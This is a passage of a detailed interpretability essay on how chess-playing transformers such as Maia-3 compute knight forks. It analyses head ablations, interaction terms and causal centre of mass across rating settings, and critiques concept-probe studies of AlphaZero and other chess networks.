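Litman points out that a signal for the combination could exist in layer 4 in a form that the policy head can't read, so the near-zero values of $I$ in the earlier layers don't rule one out. Maia-3 uses an average over all 64 squares to predict the game's result, so a fork signal on the queen's square could affect that prediction without changing the move's score.

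The policy head's formula allows one more conclusion. It multiplies a "from" vector $u$ for e4 by a "to" vector $v$ for f2. Suppose the check changed $u$ by an amount $c$, and the attack on the queen changed $v$ by an amount $q$. Then

$$(u + c)\cdot(v + q) = u\cdot v + c\cdot v + u\cdot q + c\cdot q$$

and the last term is an interaction, even though no component computed a fork. Since the measured interaction is close to zero, the two threats probably change the vector of the same square, or change the two vectors in unrelated directions. The rescaling steps blur this argument somewhat, but it fits a picture in which one component delivers both threats to one place.

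Logits from different boards are also hard to compare. Adding the same constant to every logit in a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't determine the logits' overall level, and deleting a queen may shift all of them. A shift that depends only on the queen, or only on the king's square, cancels out of $I$. It can still change which cases pass the threshold of 2.5, which is a good reason to trust the interaction term more than the percentages.

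### Ablating a single head

Everything up to this point describes what a researcher can read from the network. To find out what the fork's score depends on, Litman removed the heads of layer 5 one at a time. The output of an attention sublayer at square *i* is a sum over its heads,

$$\text{Attention}_i = \sum_h z_i^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

where $z_i^h$ is the information that head *h* has gathered and $W_O^h$ translates it into the form of the residual stream. Ablating head 5 means subtracting its term at every square.

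Over 100 forks, removing L5H5 lowered the forking move's logit by 2.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27. None of the other seven heads in the layer changed it by more than 0.14. Without L5H5, the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head. Litman gives a slightly smaller average of 2.78 in the description of chessformer_lens, the software library he wrote for this work. He later ablated every head in every layer on 300 forks, and L5H5 still had by far the largest effect.

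The 62 positions are stronger evidence than the average, because shifting all the logits equally can't change which move ranks first. But in the other 38 positions, the network still played the fork without the head that supposedly computes it.

One head, L5H5, accounts for much of a knight fork's score. This fits poorly with the idea that the fork forms gradually over many layers, but better with the idea that the model adds simpler threats together. L5H5 could collect the check and the attack on the queen separately and write both to the same square, which would explain the near-zero interaction between them.

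In the f2 position, the head directs 23.8% of its attention from e4, the knight's square, to f2, compared with 1.6% if attention were spread evenly over the 64 squares. From f2, it attends strongly to the queen and the king. The head could be moving information about the two targets to the landing square, or moving an assessment of the landing square back to the knight's square. Ablation removes both at once, so it doesn't show which matters. It also doesn't separate the effect of the geometric bias from that of the ordinary content term.

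### Pawn forks and pointless knight moves

All 500 positions were also knight forks, and L5H5's geometric bias matches a knight's move almost exactly. Litman ended his second post by raising this problem. He reported early signs that the head routes information for knight moves in general and that he had been wrong to treat it as a fork detector.

A pawn can also fork a king and queen, by attacking one on each diagonal. L5H5, the head that dominates knight forks, contributes almost nothing here, since ablating it on 250 pawn forks changed the forking move's logit by an average of +0.10. A sweep over all the heads on 300 pawn forks found no single head that dominates the way L5H5 does for knight forks.

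This rules out L5H5 as a general fork detector. If the network has a general signal for forks, it doesn't depend on this head. The pawn forks also support the distributed account's claim that the computation is spread across heads better than any of the knight results do, since no single head accounts for most of their score.

Litman then tested what the head does for knight moves that don't fork anything. The table below shows how the move's score changes when the head is removed, so a negative value means that the head normally supports the move and a positive value means that it normally suppresses the move. The ranges are standard errors.

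| Knight move | Change in logit when L5H5 is removed |
|---|---|
| Royal fork | −2.78 |
| Good move that attacks something | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Good quiet move | −0.30 ± 0.03 |
| Bad move that attacks something | +0.27 ± 0.07 |
| Bad quiet move | +0.78 ± 0.06 |
| Hollow attack on a pawn | −0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Hollow attack on a bishop | −0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Hollow attack on a rook | +0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Hollow attack on a queen | +0.56 ± 0.03 |

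A good move here is the network's own first choice. A bad move is legal but ranks about tenth or lower, with a probability of at most 2%. A quiet move creates no new attack, and an attacking move creates one that the opponent must answer, because the target is undefended or worth more than the knight. These four groups exclude captures, promotions, checks and outright blunders.

A hollow attack is a knight move that attacks something without creating a real threat. Litman measured 400 of them for each type of target and found that the head suppresses them more strongly when the target is more valuable. The head has the opposite effect on real threats. In one position where the knight attacks the queen and also occupies a strong central square, removing the head lowered the move's logit by 1.13.

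Litman now describes the head's distinctive role as suppressing aimless knight moves. Outside the forks, the head has its largest effect on bad quiet moves, nearly three times its effect on bad attacking moves. Whether suppression is its main role depends on how the effects are counted. The effect on a single fork is more than three times as large as on a single pointless move, but a typical position contains many pointless knight moves and no fork.

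The split between good and bad moves is partly circular, because the network's ranking defines which moves are good and L5H5 helps produce that ranking. Any head that raises some knight moves and lowers others would support the average top-ranked move and suppress the average low-ranked one. Labels from an independent chess engine would avoid this problem. The split between quiet and attacking moves is less circular because it depends mostly on the board. L5H5 favours attacking moves over quiet ones by 0.37 logits among good moves and 0.51 among bad ones.

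By the same test, the interaction between a move's rank and its attack is −0.67 + 0.30 − 0.27 + 0.78 = 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.10 if the samples are independent. The head's contribution is therefore close to additive here too.

Under the definition Litman uses for attacking moves, a knight's attack on a queen always requires a response, because the queen is worth more than the knight, so it could never be hollow. The moves grouped as hollow attacks must therefore have some other defect, and the head may be responding to that defect more than to the queen.

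Even so, L5H5 distinguishes between sound and empty attacks on a queen, raising one and lowering the other. The knight's relation to the queen is the same in both cases, so a head that used only the geometry of the knight's move would treat them alike. L5H5 probably relies on earlier layers for information about whether the attack works, such as which squares have defenders. That would be a case of reuse, although the reused information is again only an ingredient of the tactic.

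This leaves a fairly specific version of the distributed account for the knight fork, in which L5H5 scores knight moves by the threats they create, and a royal fork scores highest because it creates the two most serious ones. We still need to measure the head's effect on the boards with the queen deleted. The good and bad moves above exclude checks, so their values can't show how much of the 2.78 logits comes from the check alone.

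### Units that respond to forks

Monroe and colleagues report fork units in their transcoder for Maia-3, which are most active on the squares involved in the fork. This counts against the view that a fork is only a sum of simpler threats, because then no unit inside the network should respond to forks in particular.

Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, which means that a unit in layer 3 can contribute to the MLP output of layer 4 as well as that of layer 3. A unit's activation on a square has the form

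$$a = \max(0,\; x\cdot w + b - \tau)$$

where $x$ is the square's vector before the MLP, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\tau$ is a learned threshold. Monroe and colleagues trained it on an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3, and it reproduces the MLP outputs with a mean squared error of 1.6%. They then interpreted the units from the positions in which each was most active.

Labelling units by their top examples has a particular weakness with forks. Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 when a knight on the square would give check, and another 1 when it would attack the queen. With a threshold of zero, its activation is 1 for either threat alone and 2 for a fork. With a threshold of 1.5, it is inactive for either threat alone and has an activation of 0.5 for a fork. Only the unit with the high threshold detects the combination, but both units are most active on forks, so a person looking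 at the top examples would call each a fork unit. Applying the interaction formula to the activations would distinguish them, giving 0 for the low threshold and 0.5 for the high one.

Monroe and colleagues print descriptions of 38 individual units, and none mentions a fork. Besides the layer 3 unit for knight checks, several are described as responding to single threats, such as a pawn's attack on a bishop. On the distributed account, a fork is assembled from features like these. But the sample is much too small to count against the existence of fork units. If one unit in a hundred responded to forks, a random sample of 38 would include none about two-thirds of the time.

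The low reconstruction error doesn't help either. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the older network Maia-2, argues that reconstruction error alone can't show whether a set of units captures the structure of chess. It therefore checks the units against 93 labelled concepts, 64 of them piece locations and 29 properties of the board such as checks and open files. For each concept, it finds the unit that best separates positions with the concept from positions without it. Applied to forks, this check would need comparison positions with only one of the two threats, because a unit that merely adds up threats would easily pass a comparison with ordinary positions.

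Even a unit that is active only for forks might not affect the choice of move. Lin and colleagues removed or strengthened some of Leela's units and observed the result, but Monroe and colleagues report no such experiment on a fork unit.

The work on Leela also contains opposing evidence. In a difficult middlegame position, the network finds a correct sacrifice, and the units behind the move reflect several considerations a grandmaster would have. But Lin and colleagues note that none of these units explicitly represents how the knights work together on c3. This is only one position, and their method may have missed such a unit, but the result suggests that a network can choose a move that depends on a combination without representing the combination.

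If L5H5 used fork units in layers 3 and 4, they would give the fork extra credit, and the interaction term should turn positive after layer 5's attention. But it stays near zero until the end of the network. Either the units add up threats, or they detect the combination but don't affect the move's score until the last layer, if at all. The mismatch could also come from a difference between the networks, because Monroe and colleagues use the name Maia-3 for the 79-million-parameter version, and Litman studied the smallest one.

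Model size may affect whether a fork is assembled from simpler threats. In the 23-million-parameter version, Litman found that raising the rating input moves the computation of a knight fork deeper by 0.86 layers, more than the combined shifts for the check (0.40) and the queen attack (0.34). He takes this as consistent with a fork feature that is more than the check and the queen attack combined. Average depths don't have to add up the way logits do, so this is weaker evidence than an interaction in the scores would be. Litman sought access to the transcoder to look for such a feature directly, but had not obtained it when he published his second post in July.

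## Whether higher skill moves the computation to earlier or later layers

Maia-3 uses the same weights to imitate weak and strong players, so Litman could raise its skill level and check whether the computation behind a fork moved to different layers. Griffiths had predicted that higher skill would move it to earlier layers. Litman reports in his September 2026 preprint that it moved to later layers for every kind of move he measured.

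He used the 23-million-parameter version, which has 8 layers of 16 heads, and changed only the rating input, from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each of the 19 settings, he removed the 128 heads one at a time and recorded the change in one move's logit, which takes 2,432 altered passes per position. He had 500 royal forks for each of four forking pieces, the pawn, bishop, knight and rook. He left out queens, because a queen that forks a king and queen usually gets exchanged, and kings, because they can rarely fork anything safely.

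### The causal centre of mass

Write $\ell(k)$ for the move's logit at rating $k$, and $\ell_{-(l,h)}(k)$ for the same logit with head *h* of layer *l* removed. The head's causal mass is the size of the difference:

$$m_{l,h}(k) = \left|\,\ell(k) - \ell_{-(l,h)}(k)\,\right|$$

The causal centre of mass is the average layer number, with each head weighted by its mass:

$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{l,h} l \; m_{l,h}(k)}{\sum_{l,h} m_{l,h}(k)}$$

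The centre would be 2.0 if all the mass were in layer 2, and 4.0 if half were in layer 2 and half in layer 6, even if no head in layer 4 contributed. For rook forks, the centre is 3.13 at a rating of 700 and 3.63 at 2500, so it stays near the middle of the stack throughout.

Multiplying every head's mass by the same factor doesn't move the centre, so a higher rating can't shift it to later layers just by making all the effects proportionally larger. The measure's use of absolute values is a drawback, because a head that lowers the fork's score counts the same as one that raises it.

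The table gives the change in the centre, in layers, between ratings 700 and 2500, with 95% confidence intervals. The fork column covers only positions where the fork was Maia-3's top move at every rating. The best alternative is the most probable move other than the fork, and the blunder is the most probable move that lets the opponent take a piece for free. Litman chose these comparison moves once, at rating 1500, so that he could follow the same moves across all ratings.

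| Forking piece | Fork positions | Fork | Best alternative | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.519 ± 0.040 | +0.22 ± 0.04 | +0.209 ± 0.031 |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.547 ± 0.040 | +0.23 ± 0.04 | +0.249 ± 0.030 |
| Knight | 368 | +0.880 ± 0.028 | +0.29 ± 0.04 | +0.318 ± 0.030 |
| Rook | 238 | +0.522 ± 0.041 | +0.26 ± 0.05 | +0.218 ± 0.029 |

The average centre rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. When Litman shuffled the rating labels within each position 1,000 times, the observed shift was larger than the shuffled labels produced (p < 0.001).

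The centre moves very unevenly as rating rises, even though each 100-point step changes the rating input by the same amount. For knight forks, the step from 700 to 800 moves the centre 0.169 layers deeper, while the step from 2400 to 2500 moves it only 0.013. About 63% of the shift is complete by 1200. For the pawn, the last step is +0.002 ± 0.003, which can't be told apart from zero. Most of the shift therefore occurs between beginner and modest club level, with much less between club and expert level.

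Maia-3 also ranked the fork as the top move in all 368 knight positions in the table at a rating of 700, where its centre was shallowest. The extra contribution from deeper heads at higher ratings was therefore not necessary for ranking the fork first in these positions.

### Blunders deepen too

Higher skill moves the computation to somewhat later layers for every type of move, including quiet moves that attack nothing. For pawn, bishop and rook forks, roughly half of the shift also appears in the best alternative. Only the knight fork's shift is far larger than this shared part.

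Litman argues that the centre doesn't simply follow the network's confidence in a move. That confidence rises with the rating for good moves, but the centre also shifts to later layers for the best alternatives and blunders, which become less probable. The probability of the best alternatives falls from 0.13–0.15 at 700 to 0.06–0.09 at 2500, and blunders lose between a third and more than half of their probability.

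This rules out a simple link with probability but not with the logits, which the masses measure. A move's probability can fall while its logit rises, if the fork's logit rises more. Logits may differ more at high ratings. Monroe and colleagues note that weak players are less consistent and their moves harder to predict, so the network should spread its probabilities more widely for them. If the last few layers produce most of the extra difference between logits for strong players, the centre would move to later layers for good and bad moves alike. Litman could check this by plotting each comparison move's logit and total mass against the rating.

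### Puzzle themes

Litman next looked at puzzles that Lichess had already sorted by theme, using fewer rating settings. He subtracted the best other move's shift from the solution's shift in the same position, which removes most of the deepening common to both moves. For the royal knight fork, now over all 500 positions, the difference is 0.850 − 0.337 = 0.513.

| Theme | Excess shift (layers) | 95% interval |
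|---|---|---|
| Royal knight fork | +0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Smothered mate (a knight mates a hemmed-in king) | +0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Discovered attack (moving one piece uncovers another's attack) | +0.279 | 0.220 to 0.344 |
| Hanging piece (taking an undefended piece) | +0.235 | 0.182 to 0.286 |
| Fork, any piece and any two targets | +0.202 | 0.156 to 0.249 |
| Discovered check | +0.178 | 0.133 to 0.226 |
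| Mate in one | +0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in three | +0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Double check | +0.111 | 0.070 to 0.159 |
| Mate in two | +0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Very long solution without mate | +0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Skewer | +0.087 | 0.038 to 0.135 |
| Pin | +0.084 | 0.039 to 0.131 |
| Sacrifice | +0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

Mates in three don't shift more than mates in one as the rating rises, though they should if a higher rating made the network calculate further ahead and calculating further ahead took deeper layers. The intervals for mates in one, two and three overlap, and the mate in one has the largest estimate. Taking a free piece, which needs almost no calculation, shifts about twice as much as a mate in three. Litman concludes that the make-up of a move matters more than the difficulty of the puzzle, and cites a similar lack of connection between difficulty and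 depth in language models.

The two largest values both involve knights, and the general fork theme is well below both. This fits a special role for heads that follow knight moves better than a special role for forks. Sacrifices, which work only because of the moves that come afterwards, have no measurable excess.

### One steady head and two that grow

The averages don't show which heads change. L2H8 is the most important head for forks at a rating of 700. Its effect on a fork is about the same at every rating, but its share of the total mass falls as the rating rises because other heads gain mass.

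For knight forks, the gains come mainly from L5H2 and L7H12. Their effects grow four to eight times over the rating sweep, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total causal mass. L2H8's absolute effect stays the same at higher ratings, while these more specialised heads add to the total. Litman's description of the network as relying less on L2H8's general-purpose work is therefore accurate only in relative terms.

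He plotted the attention maps of these heads on one position from a game Maia-3 played against itself. L5H2's attention closely follows knight moves. Its strongest attention goes from a valuable piece's square to a square where a knight would attack that piece and another one. L7H12 has a similar but more diffuse pattern. Maps of one position are weak evidence for a head's function. In *Fork Around and Find Out*, Litman at first took L5H5 of the smallest Maia-3 for a fork detector, and L5H2 may likewise turn out to evaluate knight moves in general.

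The direction of L5H2's attention has a consequence that Litman doesn't draw. A head writes its output on the square that attends, which here is the square of the queen or king. The policy head ignores that square when it scores the knight's move. This part of L5H2's output can therefore affect the score only if an attention sublayer in layer 6 or 7 carries it to the knight's square or the landing square. L7H12 would be a natural candidate. If that is what happens, a later layer does use an earlier result about the fork, but the earlier result comes from layer 5 of an eight-layer network. (L5H2 also attends from the knight's own squares to some extent, so it may have a direct effect too.)

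### Why the centre can deepen while early work stays the same

L2H8 shows the difficulty of reading the centre as the place where the network computes a fork. Suppose a network had only two components that mattered, one in layer 2 and one in layer 6, with these invented masses:

| Rating | Mass in layer 2 | Mass in layer 6 | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 3.0 |
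| High | 0.6 | 1.2 | (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 1.2) / 1.8 = 4.67 |

The centre moves 1.67 layers deeper, yet nothing has moved out of layer 2. Generally, if extra mass $\Delta M$ with an average depth $d$ joins an existing mass $M$ centred at $C$, the shift is

$$\Delta C = \frac{\Delta M}{M + \Delta M}\,(d - C)$$

so the centre deepens whenever the new work lies below the old centre in the stack. With a centre a little above 3, any growth in layers 4 to 7 will do it, and a gain in layer 7 counts about twice as much as the same small gain in layer 5.

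This is close to what happened with the real heads, except that many heads contribute to the total. Litman calls the effect "migration", which suggests that a computation moves from one layer to another. His data on individual heads fit an addition better, where the first layer keeps its computation and another layer adds to it. He also says that the network does not route the work to wholly new circuits.

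Litman supports the ablation result with a second measure, which needs no ablation. He used the logit lens to find where a fork's logit first exceeds 75% of its final value, and that point also moves deeper as the rating rises. He presents this as a check that the choice of metric wasn't lucky. But the 75% bar depends on the final logit, so a larger late contribution raises the bar for the early layers. Here is another invented case, in which the first three layers produce exactly the same score at both ratings:

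| Rating | Logit after layer 2 | Logit after layer 5 | Final logit | 75% of final | First exceeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | Layer 2 |
| High | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 | Layer 5 |

The crossing point moves three layers later because the later layers add more. Both measures respond to this change, so their agreement shows that late contributions grow, but not whether early ones shrink or arrive later. A fixed threshold, like the 2.5 Litman used on the smallest version, would separate these cases, since in this example the fork passes 2.5 after layer 2 at both ratings. Fixed thresholds do have other faults.

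### The parts of the network he didn't remove

The ablations covered only attention heads, but each layer of this version also has an MLP. The model's vectors have 512 numbers and the MLP is twice that wide, so it has about as many weights as the layer's attention matrices. A centre computed over the heads leaves out whatever the MLPs compute. Monroe and colleagues found their fork units in MLPs, in layers 3 and 4 of a larger Maia-3. If shallow MLPs gained mass at higher ratings, the centre of the whole network might deepen less than the centre of the heads, or even move to earlier layers.

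Removing heads one at a time also tends to understate the contribution of early heads. If a layer 2 head is removed, heads in the next five layers may take over part of its job, whereas only one MLP follows a layer 7 head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing a known set of heads from GPT-2 small, an early language model, causes backup heads to compensate. These backups are still detectable when the network's rescaling steps are held fixed, so rescaling alone does not explain them. The understatement of early heads would affect Litman's result only if it grew with rating, which is possible because later heads do more at higher ratings and may compensate better.

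### Does this refute early reuse?

A head in layer 5 that reads an early feature and uses it has its mass in layer 5, so if a higher rating makes the network do more with its early features, the centre of mass gets deeper. The early-reuse account would therefore also predict, or at least allow, Litman's main result.

The steady effect of removing L2H8 is more of a problem for the early-reuse account. Removing L2H8 takes away both its direct contribution to the score and whatever later heads do with its output. If L5H2 and L7H12 depended on that output, the damage from removing L2H8 should have grown as their contributions grew four to eight times, but it stayed roughly constant. The simplest reading is that L2H8 contributes in parallel with the deeper heads and doesn't feed them. However, backup heads could hide such a dependence, and the deeper heads could take their input from other shallow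 heads or from the MLPs. The result therefore counts against one likely route for early reuse but doesn't rule out the general account.

A contrary result from Maia-3 might not refute Griffiths's prediction for another reason. The prediction concerns what a more skilled network *learns*, but Maia-3 uses the same weights at a rating of 2500 as at 700. Those weights were trained to fit players of all strengths, so the shallow layers could compute the same features for everyone, with the rating determining how much the later layers use them.

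*Playing Dumb* supports this picture for the older network Maia-2. Like Litman's paper, which it doesn't cite, the study holds the weights fixed and varies the rating. It uses positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a knight is already attacking two more valuable pieces, were about 96% accurate, and accuracy for a typical fact varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. The experimenters then retrained only the output layer. At the lowest ratings, Maia-2 now chose the best move in 82.8% of held-out positions, up from 14.4%, which shows that the earlier layers already contained the information needed for the better move.

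Maia-2 has only two transformer layers, which follow an older kind of image-processing network, so this result is weak evidence about depth. The probes also tested for forks already on the board, whereas Litman's forks arise only after the move. If Maia-3 works the same way, a probe should find the fork equally well in an early layer at ratings of 700 and 2500, and the deepening would reflect a change in how the model uses the fork.

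A rating can take effect in a different layer from the one where a researcher sees the effect. Maia-3 attaches the ratings to every square at the input, so layer 0 can already read them. The growth of L5H2 might start in layer 5, or it might follow from something the first layers did with the rating. *SoftSkill* (2026) tests where a learned "skill" input takes effect in a language model with frozen weights. The model completed 91 of 134 tasks with the trained input. Restoring the input's untrained state in layers 0 to 7 cut this to 38, while doing so in layers 24 to 31 left it at 90. The early layers had to read the skill input for it to work, even if its effects appeared in later layers. Litman could run the same test on Maia-3 by patching the 700-rated state into one layer of a 2500-rated pass.

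A direct test of the prediction needs networks that differ in what they learned. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) compares language models at different training checkpoints. It measures how much one layer's update changes, relative to its size, when the layer before it is absent. This ratio rose over training in all seven models. In one with 410 million parameters, it went from 0.35 at the start to 0.62 at the end. Later layers came to depend more on earlier ones as the models improved. That agrees with the half of Griffiths's argument about reuse, but it doesn't show that any particular feature moved to an earlier layer.

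Maia-3's three sizes are easy to compare because they have the same number of layers and the larger ones predict human moves better. If Griffiths is right, the same fork at the same rating should become decodable in an earlier layer of the larger network. Litman mentions first results suggesting that a higher rating moves the centre to later layers in all three sizes, but these compare ratings within each network. Size isn't the same as skill either, so the cleanest test would compare checkpoints of one network during training.

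### Is the knight fork more than its parts?

The knight fork's shift was larger than the shifts for the check and the queen attack combined, which Litman considers consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of its parts. This is in some tension with Litman's finding that the logits were roughly additive in the smallest version.

The comparison leaves out the deepening that all moves share, which corresponds to the baseline in the interaction formula for logits. The correct comparison therefore adds back the shift of a move with neither threat. Litman's edited boards don't include such a move. The best alternative can serve as a rough stand-in:

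| Piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Fork minus both | With the shared shift added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 0.533 | 0.284 | 0.183 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| Knight | 0.864 | 0.400 | 0.342 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Rook | 0.516 | 0.343 | 0.286 | −0.11 | +0.15 |

The omission makes Litman's case look weaker than it is. In the raw figures, the rook fork falls short of its parts, which would be odd if forks were special. With the correction, it no longer falls short, and the knight fork's excess over its parts more than triples.

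Unfortunately an excess in the centre of mass still doesn't require a fork feature. The reason is the absolute value in the definition of mass. Take a head in layer 5 that lowers the score of an ordinary knight move by 0.5 and adds 1.0 for each threat the move makes. Its effects add up perfectly. Let layer 2 have a constant mass of 0.6, and let the layer-5 head be inactive at the low rating, so that the centre starts at 2.0 on every board:

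| Board | Effect of the head at the high rating | Mass | Centre | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither threat | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.36 | 1.36 |
| Check only | +0.5 | 0.5 | 3.36 | 1.36 |
| Queen attack only | +0.5 | 0.5 | 3.36 | 1.36 |
| Fork | +1.5 | 1.5 | 4.14 | 2.14 |

The interaction is 2.14 − 1.36 − 1.36 + 1.36 = 0.78 layers, even though no component responds specifically to the combination. The numbers are invented, but L5H5 in the smallest Maia-3 is a head of this type. Repeating the analysis with signed effects would show whether this accounts for the 0.41.

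Another of Litman's edits may be better evidence. When the knight attacks two pieces that are neither king nor queen, the shift is 0.558, larger than for a check alone. For the bishop and the rook, the same double attack produces a slightly smaller shift than a check. A knight attacking two pieces at once does seem to involve deeper heads. A board where the knight attacks only one such piece would show how much of the 0.558 comes from attacking two.

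### The comparison with human players

Litman writes that the direction of the shift matches what psychologists have found in people, who plan more deeply as they gain expertise. He cites *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which used a simpler game than chess. Two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers fitted a model of tree search to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the number of moves in the best line of the fitted search tree. For most people, the depth was 4 to 6 moves.

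Thirty people planned more deeply as they improved over five sessions of play. Litman attributes much of their gain in skill to this deeper planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the average gain of 90 Elo points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, in which a player overlooks a feature of the board. In a separate experiment, people with more time per move planned more deeply but didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

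Human planning depth and layer depth in Maia-3 have only the word "depth" in common. A person who looks five moves ahead imagines five successive positions, while a layer performs one stage of computation on the current position, so no fixed number of layers corresponds to a move. The puzzle results are evidence against even a loose correspondence, because a higher rating shifted the computation toward later layers no further for mate-in-three puzzles than for mate-in-one puzzles.

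Psychologists also disagree about how much of chess expertise is search, and *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates the four-in-a-row study to this debate. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* summarises the main rival explanation, which is that experts have stored many typical arrangements of pieces, such as a knight fork, each linked to typical moves. On that view a strong player sees the fork without searching for it, which gives no reason to expect more depth of any kind.

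If Maia-3 resembles the people in the four-in-a-row study at all, it is more in their lapses of attention than in their planning. Raising the rating in Maia-2 barely changed the facts about the board that the network encoded, but it did change whether the network acted on them, much as a practised player stops overlooking a threat that was always visible.

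## Whether a feature that can be decoded is a feature that is used

Maia-2 shows that a network can encode a fact without using it. This is a problem for attempts to locate the fork by finding the layer where it becomes decodable. If a probe found forks in layer 2, the result would fit the early-reuse account, but it would fit equally well with a network whose later layers didn't use the signal.

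### Concept probes in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) mapped a large set of human chess concepts across the network layers of AlphaZero, an engine that DeepMind trained only on games against itself. The network has 20 blocks that combine information from neighbouring squares. It isn't a transformer, but each block adds its result to a running state, much as a transformer layer does.

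They defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with hand-written evaluation rules, such as its score for threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, and in a longer version of the paper McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) mention forks and pins among them. For each concept, each block and many stages of training, they fitted a separate linear probe to as many as 100,000 positions from human games. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe is

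$$g_w(z^d) = \sigma(w^T z^d + b)$$

where $z^d$ is the state after block $d$ and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A penalty on the weights stops the probe from drawing on too many of the 16,384 activations at once.

The design includes two baselines, the raw input at block 0 and the untrained network at training step 0. A probe that beats both must be decoding something that training added.

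For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. In later checkpoints, accuracy rose quickly with depth and then levelled off, typically after block 10. McGrath and colleagues took this to mean that the network finishes computing these concepts at a fairly early block, and that the later blocks choose the move or compute features that were not probed.

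The plateau fits the early-reuse account, in which the first half of the network computes features and the second half uses them. But it could also arise because each block adds to the running state, so whatever block 10 wrote is still there at block 18 unless another block overwrites it. The probe at block 18 would then succeed even if nothing after block 10 used the concept.

For some concepts, accuracy didn't level off. It kept rising through the network for the threat of mate in one, the most tactical of the examples. A probe could read Stockfish's score for imbalance, which concerns the combinations of pieces each side has, in the early blocks but not at the end. Imbalance also received almost no weight when McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's own evaluation from a handful of concepts, so the network may not have used it.

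A concept is a function of the position, so the input already contains all the information about it and no block can add any. This means $I(c; z^0) \ge I(c; z^d)$, where $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The rise in accuracy for mate threats therefore doesn't prove that later blocks were still detecting new ones. It means that the information became easier for a linear probe to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder for a person to understand. The rise also doesn't establish whether the network's later blocks extract the information, and McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

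"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" examines the largest errors of a probe trained to estimate Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 cases where the probe's estimate was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. The paper suggests that AlphaZero's network may already take such captures into account, while Stockfish leaves them to its search. If so, the probe made these errors because the network had computed something more useful than Stockfish's score.

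### Concepts that fade with depth

A concept can also become harder to decode in later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, which studies the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues. They probed four of its 18 layers (2, 5, 10 and 15) for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). In the early layers, the best probes were about 80–85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, and guessing would score 50% on balanced examples.

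Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", which would mean the network loses human concepts, or at least moves away from them, as it approaches a decision. However, their appendix gives reasons to doubt the probes.

They used three kinds. Two of them, a sparse concept vector and a logistic regression, read only a single token, the one from which the network predicts the value of its chosen move. The other reads all 79 tokens. These are some of their accuracies on standard chess:

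| Concept | Concept vector (one token) | Logistic regression (one token) | Small neural probe (all tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 81.8% | 66.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 79.6% | 62.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 70.6% | 57.2% |

It is odd that the probe with the most information does worst. Its formula is

$$S(R) = \sigma\big(v_2^T\, \text{ReLU}(R^T v_1 + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

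where $R$ holds the vectors of all the tokens, $v_1$ has one weight per token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose $v_1$ picks out the move's token and ignores the rest, and $b_1$ is large enough that nothing is negative. The formula then reduces to the logistic regression. The all-token probe could therefore always have matched it, and a gap of 13 to 17 percentage points reflects how well the probe trained, not what the network encodes. (The penalty on large weights discourages this solution.) The probe also gives each token the same weight in every position, which suits an outpost badly, because the knight may stand on d5 in one game and f4 in another.

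Only a poor probe was applied to the board's squares, and the better probes were applied elsewhere. A knight outpost could therefore be perfectly readable from the knight's own square in layer 15 even while it fades from the move's token.

The high scores in the early layers are also hard to interpret. In layer 2, the move's token presumably still encodes mainly which move it is. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances, one for each side of the board, and if the network's chosen move is such an advance, a probe could get much of its accuracy from the move alone. By layer 15, the token has to encode how good the move is, so it may encode the move's identity less strongly. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the early accuracy comes from the input, but Lomasov and colleagues report no such baseline.

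Recoding is another possibility, and it occurs in other networks. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models that learned a simple board game with X and O through reinforcement learning. Halfway through the network, the models' internal states stop differing most prominently by whose turn it is, but probes can still read the turn perfectly. The information has moved to a less prominent direction. To lower a probe's accuracy, as in the chess network, a stronger kind of recoding would have to put the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read.

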